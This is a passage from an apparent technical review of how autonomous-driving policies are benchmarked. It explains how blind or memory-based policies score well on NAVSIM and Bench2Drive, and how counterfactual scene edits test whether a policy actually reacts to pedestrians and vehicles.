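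*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, which adds a second stage. The policy plans again from artificial camera views, rendered from places the car might have reached after the first four seconds, and other vehicles now react to it. The score also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Each scene's score is the first-stage result multiplied by a weighted average over the second-stage views, with the most weight on views near the end of the policy's first plan. This multiplication makes the scores much lower than in version 1.

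Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated better with closed-loop results than a single-stage score did ($R^2$ of 0.8 versus 0.7). But those planners received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of images, so the correlation doesn't show that a planner must see those objects to score well. Cao and colleagues also discarded second-stage starting points that already broke a rule, so a policy never has to recover from being off the road.

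Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, abandoned recordings for the closed-loop simulator CARLA. The benchmark has 220 routes, five for each of 44 types of scenario. *iPad* (2025), which presents a driving policy and evaluates it on these routes, gives their length as about 150 metres, with one safety-critical scenario in each. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes without an infraction. The driving score gives partial credit:

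$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_j p_{ij},$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ completed and each $p_{ij}$ is a factor below one for an infraction on that route.

AD-MLP did not complete a single Bench2Drive route successfully. On another closed-loop benchmark, *DriveE2E* (2025), its success rate was 1 per cent. There, however, it also had the largest open-loop error of the policies tested, so the open-loop measure correctly identified the worst-performing policy. *DriveE2E* takes this as a sign that open-loop tests are still somewhat useful when the scenes are complex enough.

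### Replacing the cameras with memories

By this point it looked as if the newer benchmarks had shut out blind policies. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tried a stronger one. They began with DrivoR, a camera-based policy in two parts. An encoder condenses the camera images from one moment into 64 vectors, called tokens. A planner reads the tokens and the ego status, proposes 64 paths, scores them and picks the best. To make their blind version, MemoryDrivoR, they supplied the planner with tokens from other drives past the same place:

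1. They ran the encoder over the training recordings and stored each frame's tokens with the car's position and heading. The NAVSIM store covers four cities and takes up 6.3 gigabytes.
2. In a test, the policy receives the car's exact position but no images. It retrieves up to ten of the nearest stored frames within 20 metres, and at most one from any single drive.
3. One small network marks each memory with where it was recorded relative to the car's present position. Another compresses its 64 tokens to eight.
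4. The planner reads these tokens in place of the camera's. It starts from DrivoR's trained weights and trains further on memories, for five passes through the data on NAVSIM and twenty on Bench2Drive.

Most of the NAVSIM memories date from several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show a crossing ahead, but not whether anybody is on it. The compression also seems to discard outdated traffic. When the researchers trained decoders to recover the remembered scene from the tokens, precision for map features fell only from 49.7 to 49.1, while precision for road users fell from an already low 10.9 to 7.9.

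The ladder then looks like this. The Bench2Drive figures are driving scores, and the one for the small network belongs to AD-MLP.

| Policy | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 20.7 | 11.5 | – |
| Ego status, small network | 66.4 | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| DrivoR without cameras | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| DrivoR with a map | 86.6 | 40.8 | – |
| MemoryDrivoR | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
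| DrivoR with cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

On NAVSIM v1, a policy that could not see the traffic scored 91.1. That is well above the 84.0 of the best policies in the original NAVSIM paper's main comparison, about level with the 91.3 of the policy that won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, and only 2.6 points less than DrivoR with cameras. We can express this as the share of the gap between having no cameras and having them that memory recovers:

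$$\frac{91.1 - 72.9}{93.7 - 72.9} = \frac{18.2}{20.8} \approx 88\%.$$

The same calculation gives 91 per cent on NAVSIM v2, in spite of its reactive traffic and second stage. On Bench2Drive it gives

$$\frac{34.7 - 11.6}{61.0 - 11.6} = \frac{23.1}{49.4} \approx 47\%.$$

These shares depend on the score without cameras, which is 72.9. Löwens and colleagues removed the cameras from DrivoR by skipping the layers through which the planner reads the tokens, but they don't describe retraining it for that condition. If they didn't retrain it, a properly trained blind planner would score higher than 72.9. Even if it scored 80, memory would recover 81 per cent of the gap on NAVSIM v1, so the conclusion there is fairly safe.

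A map alone recovers 66 per cent on NAVSIM v1 and 68 per cent on v2. Löwens and colleagues suggest that memories do better because they also convey regularities such as recurring congestion. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the planner had already learned to use the output of the encoder that produced the memories, while the map went through a new encoder.

A single frame retrieved from memory was enough to score 89.8 on NAVSIM v1, and using more than six brought no further gain. With position errors typical of consumer equipment, the score fell to 86.9. Knowing where each frame was recorded mattered much more. Without that information, the score on a separate validation set was 82.6, compared with 88.9 for the full method.

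### How a policy avoids traffic it cannot see

The collision-avoidance scores on NAVSIM v1 were surprisingly close. DrivoR with cameras scored 99.0, MemoryDrivoR scored 98.3, and even the version with neither cameras nor memories scored 96.1.

The initial ego status explains much of this, because it already reflects the human driver's response to the hazard. Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second and slowing by 2.5 metres per second every second when the test scene starts. If the policy continues that braking, the car stops after 20 metres and four seconds, which is the full length of the test. Löwens and colleagues found that in most of the scenes they examined where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a crossing or a red light, the ego status already showed braking. The memory then added a reason to keep braking, such as the crossing ahead. When the task was to avoid hitting a vehicle in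 front, the version without memories usually did about as well.

A four-second test also leaves little time for anything new to happen. A pedestrian who steps out after three seconds barely affects the result, though a car on a real road would still have to respond.

Slow driving also helps. MemoryDrivoR drove more cautiously than DrivoR, particularly where traffic is usually dense, and a slower car meets fewer road users in four seconds. Its progress score was lower, at 86.0 against 90.0, which reduces the overall score by about 1.7 points under the NAVSIM formula. This is a milder form of the always-slow policy from the worked example, with the slowing confined to places that tend to be busy.

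The blind policy scored close to DrivoR even in scenes with a lot of traffic, which suggests that NAVSIM does not often require a response to the traffic present. It was 2.7 points behind DrivoR in scenes with a vehicle in front, 2.4 behind in dense traffic, and slightly ahead in 135 scenes with merging vehicles.

### Longer drives and inserted vehicles

Every Bench2Drive scenario begins with the car standing still, so its starting speed gives the policy no information about what an expert was about to do, and later speeds result from the policy's own driving. MemoryDrivoR finished 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes in which a vehicle joins a motorway ahead, because it had learned to slow down at every such junction.

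It failed mostly in situations that require sight. It succeeded on 3 per cent of routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 37 per cent for DrivoR with cameras. The figures were 4 and 27 per cent at junctions with signals or other traffic control, and 28 and 68 per cent with sudden obstacles, hard braking and vehicles cutting in.

The 47 per cent share on this benchmark depends on the measure and on the driver used for comparison. With success rates instead of driving scores, memory recovers only 25 per cent of the gap. DrivoR is also a weak driver here. It scores 61.0, far below the 85.9 of SimLingo, another camera-based policy, and the share would be 31 per cent if measured against SimLingo. Both blind versions at first tended to choose paths on which the car never set off, so the researchers made them choose by expected progress alone. This raised MemoryDrivoR from 26.6 to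 34.7 and the version without memories from 0.5 to 11.6.

A third benchmark, RealEngine, allows a closer comparison between open and closed loop because it runs both on the same 14 NAVSIM scenes over the same short horizon. It also has 21 tests with extra road users inserted and 28 in which two copies of the policy meet. The scores use NAVSIM's formula.

| RealEngine test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
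|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| Closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| Inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Two copies of the policy | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |

In open loop, the memories were as good as cameras. In closed loop, the camera version kept its score and the memory version lost about 15 points. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to the ego status, which reflects the human driver only until the policy's first action. With other road users inserted, the memory version did worse than a version with neither memories nor cameras, mostly because of collisions. This may be because a policy that knows the road drives further along it and so reaches the inserted vehicle. Each row has few scenes, so the exact differences are less reliable than the general pattern.

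The results on HUGSIM are harder to interpret. According to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), this closed-loop simulator rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions, and its score weights route completion by safety and comfort at each step. DrivoR scored 36.4 with cameras, 32.2 with memories and 29.1 with neither, although the drives lasted up to 56 seconds. Löwens and colleagues point out that the 87 scenarios come from only 12 mostly straight routes and are probably easy, but in that case DrivoR should have scored more than 36.4 with cameras. All three versions had trained only on NAVSIM, so perhaps DrivoR could not use the unfamiliar rendered images well. On the 33 scenarios of medium difficulty, it scored 18.0 with cameras and 19.7 without, while UniAD, which had trained on nuScenes, scored 46.4. UniAD's result suggests that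 cameras can help a good deal on these scenarios, though UniAD did much worse than DrivoR on the hardest ones.

HUGSIM also shows why an evaluator should report the size of the gap as well as the share recovered. Memory recovers 42 per cent of the gap on HUGSIM, nearly the same as on Bench2Drive, but the gap is 7 points on one and 49 on the other.

### What the blind scores leave open

DrivoR may well respond to traffic when it has cameras. But a score of 93.7 is not much evidence that a policy does so, because a policy can score 91.1 without seeing the traffic. To find out, an evaluator has to change the traffic, for instance by removing a pedestrian from the recording. Löwens and colleagues say that their experiments support only a claim about benchmarks, and that it would be unsafe to conclude that cameras matter less on real roads.

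A rival explanation is that DrivoR, a camera-based policy, might recognise a street and recall what drivers did there, since the training and test scenes of both benchmarks largely come from the same places. To check, the researchers used geographical splits, in which a policy is tested only in places missing from its training data. They trained DrivoR without Pittsburgh and tested it on the NAVSIM v2 scenes from that city. It scored 42.7, compared with 39.0 for the version that had also trained on Pittsburgh. On Bench2Drive, leaving two of the twelve towns out of training changed the driving score in those towns from 61.0 to 61.2.

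If DrivoR had depended on memorizing these places, its scores should have fallen. The increase in Pittsburgh has no obvious explanation and may be partly chance. But the test covers only one policy, and it can reveal only memorization of particular places, not shortcuts that work in every town. The splits also don't fix the benchmark, because a policy can detect the layout of a new street correctly and still ignore the cars in it.

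### Separating ego status from the scene

Some researchers have tried to change the policies instead of the benchmarks. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that policies such as VAD rely on ego status because they mix it in too early, while still building their picture of the surroundings. The paper's own policy, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that plans from a picture of the scene built without ego status and another that includes ego status. A further module combines the two.

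The test gave AdaptiveAD and VAD false speeds and left the images unchanged. The table shows the average L2 error on nuScenes (lower is better) and the driving score on Bench2Drive (higher is better).

| Speed given to the policy | VAD, nuScenes | AdaptiveAD, nuScenes | VAD, Bench2Drive | AdaptiveAD, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 4.08 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
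| Half | 3.05 | 2.41 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| One and a half times | 3.22 | 2.74 | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 | 5.06 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

Tang and colleagues describe AdaptiveAD as markedly more resilient than VAD. It does better in every row of the results, but it was also better before the speed was altered. On nuScenes, a false speed of zero multiplied VAD's error by 9.1 and AdaptiveAD's by 8.7. Halving the speed multiplied both errors by about five, and at one and a half times the true speed, AdaptiveAD's error grew by the larger factor. The difference was large and in AdaptiveAD's favour only at 100 metres per second (360 kilometres per hour). On Bench2Drive, a speed of zero lowered each policy's score by just under 30 points. On NAVSIM, AdaptiveAD did somewhat better, losing 25 points at zero speed where VAD lost 30. AdaptiveAD is more accurate than VAD, but the evidence that it relies less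 on ego status is modest.

Ego status may also leak into the branch that is meant to work without it, because part of the training makes that branch's representation of the scene more like the other branch's. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue from the design that the effect is negligible, but they don't measure it.

Giving a planner a false speed is an awkward way to test whether it uses information about its surroundings. A car moving at 20 metres per second needs far more room to stop than one moving at 5, so a good planner should respond to its speed, and a wrong value would lead to bad plans even from a policy that perceives the scene perfectly. To test whether AdaptiveAD brakes for a stopped vehicle, an evaluator would have to give it the car's true speed and change the stopped vehicle instead.

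## Changing one thing in a recorded scene

The direct way to find out whether a policy brakes for a stopped vehicle is to give it the same recorded scene twice, once with the vehicle and once without, and compare the two plans. The car's speed, the route command and the rest of the image stay the same, so any difference must come from the vehicle or from a flaw in the editing. Such a change to a single element is a counterfactual edit. The test needs only recordings, an image editor and a finished policy, and it has five steps:

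1. Choose frames in which the object should affect the plan, and some in which it should not.
2. Remove the object, or add one, in every image the policy receives.
3. Make another edit that should leave the plan alone, such as repainting a parked car. This shows how far the plan moves for reasons unrelated to the object.
4. Check both edits with a detector that is independent of the policy. It should no longer find a removed object, and it should still find everything else.
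5. Run the policy on each version with the same speed, command and random seed. Measure how far the plan moved and whether it moved in the right direction.

Choosing the frames is hard because most visible objects have no bearing on the plan. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in nuScenes scenes into three groups. An object is active if the car would have moved differently without it, dormant if it could become active within half a second, like a pedestrian who might step off the kerb, and otherwise a distractor. Removing an active object should change the plan, but removing a distractor should not. Dormant objects make poor test cases because a careful driver may already be slowing for the pedestrian at the kerb. A language model did the first sorting, and human reviewers had to correct something in 46 per cent of the 3,189 samples, so an evaluator should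 not rely on software alone for this step. The benchmark describes its changes in words without editing the images, so it tests whether a policy can follow a written premise.

### Making an edit that changes only the object

To remove a pedestrian or vehicle, an editor marks its outline and fills it with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. The outline does not include the object's shadow, its reflection in a wet road or the glow of its lamps. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which also edits shadows and glare outside the outline, scored highest, averaging 4.61 against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The researchers still inspected its output and discarded faulty edits, such as one that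 removed a vehicle but left the red glare of its tail lights. A policy that brakes for lamps might keep braking in that scene, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the vehicle had no effect.

Adding an object is harder than removing one, because a new vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground. In *TrafficImag* (2026), which edits views from roadside cameras, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0 per cent of removals and 76.7 per cent of insertions, and the other editors had similar gaps. Restricting the edits also helps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), which uses edits to interpret features inside a network, a model may propose at most one change per image, chosen from a list of ten.

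### The Check-Up and its measures

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison applied this kind of procedure, which they called the Check-Up, to six released policies. LTF and DiffusionDrive use the front camera and ego status, and DiffusionDriveV2 adds laser readings. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a model trained on images and text. The tests used 246 scenes from the Singapore part of NAVSIM and 236 nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore, with pedestrians near the car's path.

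The researchers removed one pedestrian from each front-camera image by inpainting and deleted the matching laser points. They also made an edit that should not matter, giving the images a night-time look by darkening them, reducing the colour and adding a blue tint and noise. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5 per cent of the images after removal and in 89.9 per cent of the night-style images. To test whether inpainting alone would change the plans, the researchers pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. These patches had 5 to 17 per cent of the effect of removing a pedestrian, so most of the response to the removal came from the pedestrian.

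Let $X^O_t$, $X^R_t$ and $X^N_t$ be the positions that a policy plans for time $t$ from the original image, the image with the pedestrian removed and the night-style image. Two displacements average the distance between plans over 26 moments, from 0 to 2.5 seconds:

$$F = \frac{1}{26}\sum_t \lVert X^O_t - X^R_t\rVert, \qquad I = \frac{1}{26}\sum_t \lVert X^O_t - X^N_t\rVert.$$

$F$ is the change due to the pedestrian and $I$ is the change due to the lighting. Neither shows whether the change was an improvement. For that, the researchers used hazard sensitivity, which they computed only where the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the person:

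$$HS = \tfrac14\left[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh(\Delta S / 1\,\text{m})\right].$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value for the original image minus the value with the pedestrian removed. $A$ is 1 if the car never touches the pedestrian and 0 if it does. $C$ is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. $T$ is the fraction of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the car comes within a metre of the pedestrian, and $S$ is the average clearance. HS runs from −1 to 1, and a policy that ignores pedestrians scores 0.

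Scaling is the rank correlation between HS and the braking that the scene demands,

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2\max(d-2,\ 0.5)},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $d$ the distance to the pedestrian. Specificity covers scenes in which the pedestrian requires no reaction. It equals $e^{-F/0.5\,\text{m}}$, so it is 1 if removing the pedestrian leaves the plan where it was. The lighting ratio is the mean of $F$ divided by the mean of $I$. Exposure, the simplest measure, is the length of the planned path relative to the human driver's.

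In an invented case, a car travels at 4 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 10 metres ahead. With the pedestrian removed, the policy keeps its speed and its path ends exactly where the pedestrian was. With the pedestrian in view, it brakes at $a_{\text{req}} = 1$ m/s² and its path ends 3.1 metres short of the pedestrian.

- The two plans differ by $\tfrac12 t^2$ metres at time $t$, which averages to $F = 1.06$ metres.
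- Contact becomes a miss, so $\Delta A = 1$. The clearance, which allows 1.4 metres for the car's half-width and the pedestrian's body, now stays above a metre, so $\Delta C = 1$.
- Without the pedestrian, the car came within a metre after 1.9 seconds. Now it never does, so $\Delta T = 1 - 1.9/2.5 = 0.24$.
- The average clearance grows by 1.06 metres, and $\tanh(1.06) = 0.79$.

HS is therefore $(1 + 1 + 0.24 + 0.79)/4 = 0.76$. If the night-style edit moves the plan by 0.5 metres, the lighting ratio for this scene is $1.06/0.5 = 2.1$.

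### What the six policies did

No policy came near these values on the nuScenes frames. The last column of the table gives the percentage of plans that hit the pedestrian, with and without the pedestrian in the image, when the policy received a speed of 8 metres per second.

| Policy | Exposure | HS | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Collisions, in view / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
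| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6 / 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1 / 6.1 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5 / 36.6 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1 / 29.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2 / 11.2 |

When the researchers replaced the policy's plan with the human driver's recorded path, HS was 0.57. They treat this only as a reference point, because the human path also differs from the policy's for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

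The pedestrian affected the plan more than the lighting did in only 4 to 23 per cent of the 246 NAVSIM scenes. The researchers also counted cases of genuine avoidance, in which the plan moved by at least half a metre and the average clearance grew by at least half a metre. In most of the scenes the recorded car was standing still, and staying put is then usually correct, so they also ran each scene with the speed input set to 4 and to 8 metres per second. This gave 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the person, so a reaction was necessary. Only 15 of these 787 (1.9 per cent) showed genuine avoidance.

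At the recorded speeds, the plan moved noticeably in 121 of 1,476 cases. It gained clearance in 43 of them and lost clearance in 42, which looks random. Much of this comes from SimLingo, which moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. The other five moved away more often than towards. DiffusionDrive seldom reacted, but when it did, the median gain in clearance was 2.16 metres.

### Safety from short plans

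DiffusionDrive's plans cover half the distance that the human drivers covered. They hit few pedestrians mainly because a short path reaches few people. Seeing the pedestrian made little difference, as the collision rate was 7.6 per cent with the pedestrian in view and 9.2 per cent with the pedestrian erased. The collision rate could rise if further training made the policy drive at a normal pace. AutoVLA plans about as far as a human drives, and its plans hit the pedestrian in nearly a third of cases.

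The researchers conclude that collision rates track how far a policy plans to drive, not what it perceives. This is roughly right but leaves much unexplained. Alpamayo-1.5 plans slightly further than AutoVLA but collided about a third as often. DiffusionDriveV2 plans much further than DiffusionDrive but collided less than half as often. Seeing the pedestrian also made a larger relative difference for DiffusionDriveV2 than for any other policy, but it avoided only a few collisions this way, which could be chance.

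Standard scores do not show any of this. Removing the pedestrian changed the policies' L2 error on nuScenes by at most 0.07 metres. Under the NAVSIM v2 score, AutoVLA ranked first of the six policies across all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

### How much the lighting comparison can bear

The lighting ratio is the least convincing of the measures. The night-style edit alters every pixel in every image the policy receives, while the removal alters one patch in one image. The size of $I$ depends on how dark the researchers chose to make the picture, so a ratio of 1 has no special meaning. A milder edit would have raised every policy's ratio. Manalu and colleagues instead used the change in the plan when the cameras go blank as their reference, and blanking at least has a fixed strength.

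The ratio also depends on the mix of scenes. Suppose the policy from the worked example meets nine harmless pedestrians for every one in its path, and each harmless one moves its plan by 0.1 metres. Its mean $F$ is then $(1.06 + 9 \times 0.1)/10 \approx 0.2$ metres. If $I$ is 0.5 metres in every scene, the ratio is 0.39. That is within the range for the six policies, even though this policy brakes when it should and otherwise holds steady. The figure of 4 to 23 per cent has the same problem, because most of the NAVSIM scenes called for no reaction.

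How the plans changed with lighting is stronger evidence, because darkness may justify slowing down but never speeding up. Under the night-style edit, DiffusionDrive planned to go 37 per cent faster, SimLingo 16 per cent and LTF 12 per cent, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six systems with laser readings, slowed by 8 per cent. The edit did not change those readings.

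### Objections to the avoidance count

The count of 15 in 787 is better evidence than the ratio because it includes only cases that called for a reaction, but it depends heavily on the substituted speeds. Only 53 of the 787 cases use the recorded speeds, and only one of those was a genuine avoidance. That is also 1.9 per cent, but a single case can't confirm a rate. In the other 734 cases, the policy received a speed that the car did not have. LTF and DiffusionDrive read a single moment, so the image does not necessarily contradict the speed in an obvious way. AutoVLA reads four successive frames from each camera, and in many scenes those frames show that the car is stationary while the speed input is 8 metres per second. A policy could reasonably produce a poor plan from contradictory inputs. Some of the pedestrians may also have walked in front of the car only because it had stopped.

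High speeds also make some of the hazards unavoidable. In the nuScenes frames, the pedestrians stand as close as 5 metres. At that distance and 8 metres per second, $a_{\text{req}}$ is $64/6 \approx 10.7$ m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. A good policy would still brake as hard as it could, but most of these plans hardly changed. In the 787 NAVSIM cases, the median gain in clearance was at most 0.03 metres for every policy.

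The other objections do less damage to the count:

- The 2.5-second horizon hides any braking planned for later. But in all 787 cases the car would have come within a metre of the pedestrian inside the 2.5 seconds, so later braking would not have helped.
- The researchers edited only the front camera and therefore kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian. This avoids contradictory views, but leaves out people who are also visible from the side.
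- Some policies were working outside their training domain. On the nuScenes frames this applies to SimLingo, which trained in CARLA, and to the three policies trained on NAVSIM data. On the NAVSIM scenes it applies only to SimLingo, so it can't explain why the other five so rarely avoided anyone there.
- The researchers set the thresholds themselves. The half-metre requirement for genuine avoidance is lenient, since steady braking at 0.5 m/s² would meet it in the worked example. The pass mark of 0.15 for HS is also far below the human figure. The pass mark of 0.8 for specificity matters more, as LTF fails it with 0.78 and Alpamayo-1.5 passes with 0.84.
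- In 8.5 per cent of the removals the detector still found a pedestrian. When the researchers kept only edits that passed the detector, the lighting ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1.

Every test of this kind is also limited because it examines a single plan made from one moment, while a car on the road makes a new plan several times a second. A policy whose first plan ignores the pedestrian may brake half a second later, when the person fills more of the image.

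### Which verdicts carried over to the other side of the road

Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. Before computing any result for the Singapore frames of nuScenes, the Wisconsin researchers wrote down seven predictions based on the 88 Boston frames. They then tested them on five policies, leaving out Alpamayo-1.5 because NVIDIA released it after they had registered the predictions. Four held:

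- The lighting edit moved every policy's plan more than the pedestrian did.
- The policies kept nearly the same order of exposure, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- They kept roughly the same order of specificity, with a rank correlation of 0.60.
- SimLingo collided most, and about equally often with and without the pedestrian in view.

The specificity result only just met its threshold of 0.60. With five policies, 21 of the 120 possible orderings score at least that high, so chance alone would meet the threshold about one time in six.

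Three predictions failed. The researchers predicted that hazard sensitivity would stay reliably below 0.15, but the upper confidence limits for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were 0.18 and 0.20. They predicted that more than 70 per cent of the individual values would stay within their Boston ranges, but only 60 per cent did. They also predicted that policies whose responses to the pedestrian and to the lighting pointed in unrelated directions would change least between cities, but found the opposite. An evaluator could therefore carry over a ranking by exposure from one city to another, but not the measured values.

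The researchers also checked which Boston measurements predicted how often each policy would keep clear of pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes. Specificity predicted this best, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Counting planned collisions with pedestrians on nuScenes requires no editing and reached 0.81. With only six policies, the difference is too small to be meaningful. The edits are more useful for explaining why a policy keeps clear of pedestrians than for ranking policies.

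### Deleting road users from a list

Researchers can avoid inpainting if the policy takes a list of objects instead of images. They can then remove a pedestrian by deleting one entry, which leaves no blurred patch or shadow behind.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, did this with motion forecasters, which predict paths from a map and the positions and speeds of road users. They used recordings from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, and had the forecasters predict the path of the car that made each recording. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might have influenced the driver. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it, so that the rest would almost certainly be irrelevant. On average, 13 per cent of road users were relevant.

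Error is the distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. Deleting every irrelevant road user barely changed the average error. For MultiPath++, one of the forecasters, it rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. Errors in individual scenes changed much more, with some rising and others falling. The typical change in a single scene for MultiPath++ was 0.141 metres, or 37.5 per cent of the original error. Across the forecasters, the typical change ranged from 25 to 38 per cent.

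Roelofs and colleagues used a fairer control than the Check-Up's lighting edit. They deleted the relevant road users in one condition and an equal number of irrelevant ones in another. The average change was 0.145 metres for relevant road users and 0.051 metres for irrelevant ones, so the forecasters responded nearly three times as strongly to the road users that mattered. Deleting all the irrelevant ones, usually a far larger number, produced a change of 0.131 metres. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that scenes with so few road users may be rare in the training data, in which case part of this response reflects unfamiliarity rather than reliance on irrelevant cars. A few predictions also stopped following the road layout once those cars were gone, so some forecasters may rely on cars as a cue to where the road runs. Randomly dropping parked or stationary road users during training reduced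 one forecaster's sensitivity from 25.1 to 22.3 per cent.

The error fell after a deletion in a large share of scenes, including 42.7 per cent of those that had lost their relevant road users. The recorded path is no longer the right answer once the road users that explain it are gone, so error against the recording is a poor measure for this kind of edit. $F$ avoids this problem by comparing the two predictions directly.

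Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, moved objects as well as deleting them. Their policy drives in CARLA, where it scores well in closed loop, and it receives the true position and size of nearby objects. It learned by imitating a rule-based expert. They altered single scenes by hand and looked at how the plan changed:

- They moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and then to the side of the road. The policy still planned to swerve as though the site blocked its lane.
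- They left the site's warning sign in place and removed the cones behind it. The policy planned to drive straight into the sign.
- They turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees while oncoming traffic blocked the way round an obstacle. The planned speed jumped to that of normal driving.
- They placed the car less than 6 metres from a parked vehicle that was about to pull out. The policy planned to drive on at 36 kilometres per hour, although it had correctly planned to wait from further back.

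The rotation result arose because the expert turned out of its lane only when the road was free. In the training data, a turned car therefore always had a clear road ahead, and the policy learned to use the car's angle as a sign that nothing was coming, much as a copycat policy uses its last action to predict the next one. The policy also used a shortcut at the construction site, where it responded to the presence of cones but not to their position.

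These demonstrations cover only a handful of scenes, so they show that the shortcuts exist but not how often they cause trouble. Some of the bad plans may also just be responses to unfamiliar positions, because training rarely included a car close to an obstacle or at an odd angle. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect camera-based policies trained in CARLA to share these faults, because the faults come from the expert and the scenarios. That is plausible, but a camera-based policy could learn different shortcuts from the same drives.

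### Measuring the encoder instead of the plan

In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made edits like the Check-Up's but measured something different, to test whether a driving policy's tokens capture what matters for driving. Before planning, the policy, also called SparseWAM, compresses each camera frame into 16 tokens and predicts how they will change.

The researchers selected NAVSIM frames by rule. In 400 daytime frames, another vehicle was 5 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane, and in another 400 the road was empty for 40 metres. An image editor removed the vehicle from the first set and added a pedestrian to the empty roads. It also made night and rain versions of the frames with a vehicle. Two people checked that each edit was complete, that nothing else had changed and that the image looked real. They rejected 1.82 per cent of the first attempts, which is surprisingly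 low compared with the failure rate of about 23 per cent that *TrafficImag* reports for inserting vehicles, though the tasks and standards differ. The researchers do not mention checking the edits with an automatic detector.

For each pair of images, the researchers measured how much the encoder's output changed relative to its size. They then divided the average change for the vehicle and pedestrian edits by the average for night and rain. SparseWAM's encoder averaged 0.736 for the vehicle and pedestrian edits and 0.520 for night and rain, a ratio of 1.41. Three general-purpose encoders had ratios between 0.19 and 0.43, so night and rain changed their output more than the vehicle and pedestrian edits did.

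Some of this difference probably comes from how the encoders store an image. DINOv2, one of the three, produces 3,936 tokens, each tied mainly to a small patch of the picture. Removing a car mostly affects the patches where the car was, while nightfall affects all of them. SparseWAM's 16 tokens each draw on the whole frame, so one missing car can change every token. The low ratio for DINOv2 therefore doesn't show that its tokens lack information about the car.

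A large shift in the tokens also doesn't mean that the policy brakes, because the planner's output could stay the same or change in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues already have 800 image pairs in which a vehicle disappears or a pedestrian appears. Running the complete policy on these pairs would show whether its plans change as they should.

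## Paired tests in closed-loop simulation

An edited recording tests only a single plan. In a closed-loop simulator, an evaluator can make the same kind of change to the scene, such as adding a stopped lorry, then let the policy drive and see whether it stops in time.

Small errors can accumulate in a closed-loop test. If a policy holds a heading one degree too far to the left at 10 metres per second, the car drifts about 17 centimetres each second. After ten seconds without a correction, it is 1.7 metres off its line, with half the car in the next lane. In an open-loop test, every new plan starts from where the human driver was, so the error never grows. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about open-loop benchmarks generally. In a closed-loop test, the car's speed also no longer reflects a human driver's response to the hazard.

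In closed-loop simulation, the evaluator loses some control over the comparison. Two runs that begin identically diverge after the first different action, because the car is then in a different place and the traffic responds to it. A closed-loop pair can show that a change led to a crash, but an edited image is better for finding out what the policy reacted to at a given moment.

### How a paired route works

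*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in a pair share the same road, starting positions, traffic and destination. One is familiar, with a standard CARLA scenario or no scenario. The other has one deliberate change, such as a deer crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The 200 routes average 219 metres and are spread over a map of 100 square kilometres. Policies must not train on the new scenarios, whereas most CARLA benchmarks test policies on the kinds of scenario they trained on.

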